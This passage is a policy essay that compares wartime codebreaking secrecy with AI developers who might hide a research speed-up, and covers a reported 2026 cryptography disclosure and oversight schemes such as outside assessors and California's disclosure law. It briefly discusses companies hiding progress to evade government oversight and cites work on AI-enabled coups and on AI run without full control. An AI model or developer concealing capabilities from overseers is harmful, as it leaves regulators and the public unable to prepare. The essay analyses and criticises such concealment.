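An AI developer's rivals are better placed to see through cover stories than the Germans were. The German navy did not seriously try to break its own Enigma until July 1944, so it had little idea how hard the job was. AI companies all use AI in their research, so a company whose staff have become much faster will expect the same of its competitors.

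So the leader probably could not hide that it had sped up, but it might hide by how much, and that could be enough. Over two years, a leader moving at twice the normal pace would gain 24 months on a rival moving at the normal pace. If the rival believed the leader was moving at only 1.3 times the normal pace, it would expect the lead to grow by about seven months.

### Keeping the circle small

Churchill could cut his list of recipients to thirty-one because Ultra arrived as messages, which officials could lock in a box, but researchers experience a speed-up directly in their own work. They also change jobs, and California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Researchers who move are not allowed to take confidential files, but they will still remember how fast the work was going.

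The company's own interests also favour revealing a speed-up. Good researchers want to work where progress is fastest, and investors pay more for a company that is pulling ahead. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably dangerous. Because a speed-up would please investors but worry governments, a company has a reason to describe it differently to each. American securities law limits this. A company need not tell investors everything they would like to know, but it may not mislead them by omitting facts that would change the meaning of what it does say.

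A determined company could still divide up the knowledge so that each team knew about its own work and only a few executives saw the totals for computing power, test scores and unreleased models. This would hide the size of the speed-up better than it would hide the fact that there was one.

### What exposure would cost

If Germany had discovered that the Allies were reading Enigma, it could have shut them out by changing its cipher system. A company that discovers a rival's speed-up has no similar way to end it. It can copy the rival's methods, try to steal them, spend more or ask a government to intervene, but none of these would immediately slow the rival's researchers.

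Axelrod and Iliev's rule assumes that exposure destroys the whole value of a secret, *V*. Suppose instead that the advantage is still worth *V*′ after exposure. Exposure then costs only the difference, so the holder should use the advantage when

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)(*V* − *V*′).

In the earlier dice example with *S* at 0.5, the expected loss from using the secret was about 3.4. If half the value survives exposure, the loss falls to 1.7 for the same *V*. Half is a reasonable guess for a speed-up. If a leader works at twice the normal pace and exposure helps a rival go from the normal pace to 1.5 times it, the leader still pulls ahead, but at half the previous rate.

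A speed-up therefore resembles the proximity fuze more than Enigma, because the main danger is that others will copy it. The method most needs to be kept secret, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. The risk of copying is a much weaker reason to hide that the speed-up exists. There is a stronger reason if a government would halt the research once it knew, since *V*′ could then be close to zero. But a company that hides its research for that reason is evading oversight, which is hard to compare with deceiving an enemy.

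### The cryptography statement of December 2026

AI research can also produce secrets that work much more like Ultra. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its rival OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Anyone who kept such a weakness secret might be able to read other people's messages until those people changed their encryption.

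The companies gave the people at risk only a partial warning. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. They also moved the date of their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

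Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody.

Keeping the December findings entirely secret would have made little sense for either company. A company has no lawful way to profit from reading strangers' messages, whereas a signals intelligence agency could use a broken cipher every day. The secret was also unlikely to last, since two companies had already found weaknesses independently. If four other groups each had a 20% chance of finding the same thing within a year, there would be only a 41% chance that none of them did.

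Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Users need time to replace a weak algorithm, and a published method would help attackers at once. This is a better reason to withhold the method than to withhold the names of the algorithms, since users could have used the names to decide what to replace first. But with the names, every other AI laboratory would also have known where to look.

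### What the visible actions revealed

People began guessing before anyone had announced anything. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a still-empty web page where a panel of 21 cryptography experts was going to publish a statement. Elon Musk passed on rumours that a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim.

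The panel's statement turned out to concern a different, purely theoretical result, which Anthropic published that day. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes some of the early talk also to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". The public was right that somebody was withholding a discovery, but had guessed this largely from evidence about something else.

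On 2 December the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its technical advice listed older algorithms to look for. Most secure web connections had long depended on RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves, which need shorter keys. The NSA's list included the popular 256-bit curves but left out RSA and two larger curves. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concluded from this the same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

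Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified RSA and one of the larger curves, so he would have expected much the same list without any new attack. By the odds method, a list almost as likely without a new attack as with one is very weak evidence of an attack.

| What people could see | What it suggested | Another explanation |
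|---|---|---|
| The NSA's list of older algorithms | The 256-bit curves were weak | Earlier guidance had already left them out |
| The NSA's acceptance of a "hybrid", a mix of old and new algorithms that it had previously advised against | The NSA was in a great hurry | The hybrid was the easiest option to install |
| The companies' earlier date for their own switch | They took the threat seriously | They wanted to set an example, or feared quantum computers |
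| Britain's unchanged timetable | The attack was not yet practical for most attackers | Much British traffic already had the new protection |

The change of policy on hybrids is better evidence than the list, because it departed from the NSA's normal advice. But it shows how urgent the NSA thought the problem was, and gives little indication of which algorithm had failed. The clearest clue came from a leak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. However, cryptographers may call a cipher broken when an attack is only easier than it should be.

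SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) took the omission of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He may have been cautious, but broad advice from someone who knows the secret also helps to hide the weak point, much as the decoy targets did when the Allies bombed the two ammunition factories.

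British officials confirmed the discovery but gave few details. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the National Cyber Security Centre had heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. Its technology chief said the discovery was new and valid, and that there was no immediate threat.

Partial disclosure left what CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes as an "information vacuum", which people filled with predictions of disaster. Soghoian worries that organisations will rush the change and break important systems. As he understands it, the people who could have calmed these fears had promised secrecy and would lose access to the details if they spoke.

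The companies also revealed, by mentioning unreleased models, that their private systems could find new flaws in mathematics that experts had studied for decades. They withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders could not judge how quickly that ability had developed. Those dates might have been more useful than the name of the curve to a rival trying to measure a research speed-up.

### When the holder is a state

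A government can exploit a secret lead in AI without selling anything. It can apply better models to codebreaking, weapons design or military planning, and it can prosecute people who disclose the secret.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has already kept a secret of this kind. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list and advised suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum algorithms. It gave quantum computers as the reason. Wang argues that this reason makes little sense, because the NSA brought back RSA at the same time, and a large quantum computer would break RSA as well. If he is right, quantum computing was a cover story, and the NSA could keep reading some traffic while steering American secrets away from the weakness.

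The theory is possible but unproven. The NSA said it kept RSA because older systems would stay in use for longer than it had planned. The British statement that the discovery was new is also weak evidence against Wang's theory, because an ally protecting the NSA's secret would have said the same.

The American government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions, because a weakness that helps an agency spy abroad also exposes citizens at home.

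A state has more to fear than a company if a rival partly discovers its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain lasting dominance. A government that knew of a secret project but could not judge its size might assume the worst and act early, though an announced lead could also provoke an attack. Secrecy therefore protects a state best when it is complete, but the rumours of November 2026 suggest that complete secrecy would be hard to keep.

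States also depend on companies for the most advanced AI. In the cryptography case, the US government learned of the weaknesses from private developers and then considered taking more control. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that possible rules included requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the government a first look at findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the effort to "a secret regulatory regime".

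The companies objected that foreign laboratories do research too. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy for long, since American rules would not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same flaw. It is a weaker argument against giving the government a first look, which might let it protect its own systems sooner. But a developer that expects to lose control of its research after reporting a discovery has a reason to report less.

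### Who is left uninformed

There are serious arguments for secrecy. A trained model can be copied like any other file, and thieves could learn from a public announcement which company's model is most worth stealing. An announcement could also intensify a race between developers. If one says it has doubled its pace, its competitors may cut safety testing to keep up.

Silence can also make rivals race harder, because a company that cannot see how far behind it is may overestimate the gap. Nobody has good evidence on whether rivals race harder against a lead they can measure or one they have to guess at, so the risk of racing does not clearly favour secrecy. The risk of theft does favour it clearly, but mainly for methods, model files and security arrangements.

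During the war the Allies kept Ultra secret from their own citizens as well as from Germany, but most of those citizens wanted what the secrecy protected. People outside an AI company share no such interest with its managers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that outsiders could suffer if a company used AI it did not fully control to build the next generation, or if it controlled its AI and used it to gather power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), add that leaders who now need the cooperation of soldiers and officials might be able to replace them with AI. Fewer people could then refuse to help a small group with exclusive access to the best systems.

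Secrecy would also keep regulators from preparing in time. A government that believed AI research was still progressing at its old pace would schedule its rules and emergency measures too late. Washington's handling of Magic similarly left commanders in Hawaii without information they might have used. A developer can therefore justify hiding how its speed-up works far more easily than hiding the speed-up itself from the people responsible for public safety.

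### Between silence and publication

One compromise is to let a few outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

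Like Ultra's recipients, these assessors know the secret and accept rules about using it, but unlike the recipients, they are supposed to tell the public what it means. An outsider's estimate is more believable than a company's own, and it can show the size of a speed-up without revealing the method, as METR's did.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could end their access. A company that wanted to hide a speed-up would not have invited them.

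Legal duties apply to reluctant companies too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so officials can learn about an unreleased model without revealing it to the company's competitors. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

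But the Californian duty concerns catastrophic risk, and a company could submit every required summary without stating how fast its research was going. If the company judged that doubling its pace created no such risk, officials might never learn of the speed-up. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue.

The European Union's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which can give regulators notice before release. However, most of the Act's duties apply to providers that put a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. It is therefore debatable how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only to build its successors, and a company hiding a speed-up would keep that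 kind of model to itself.
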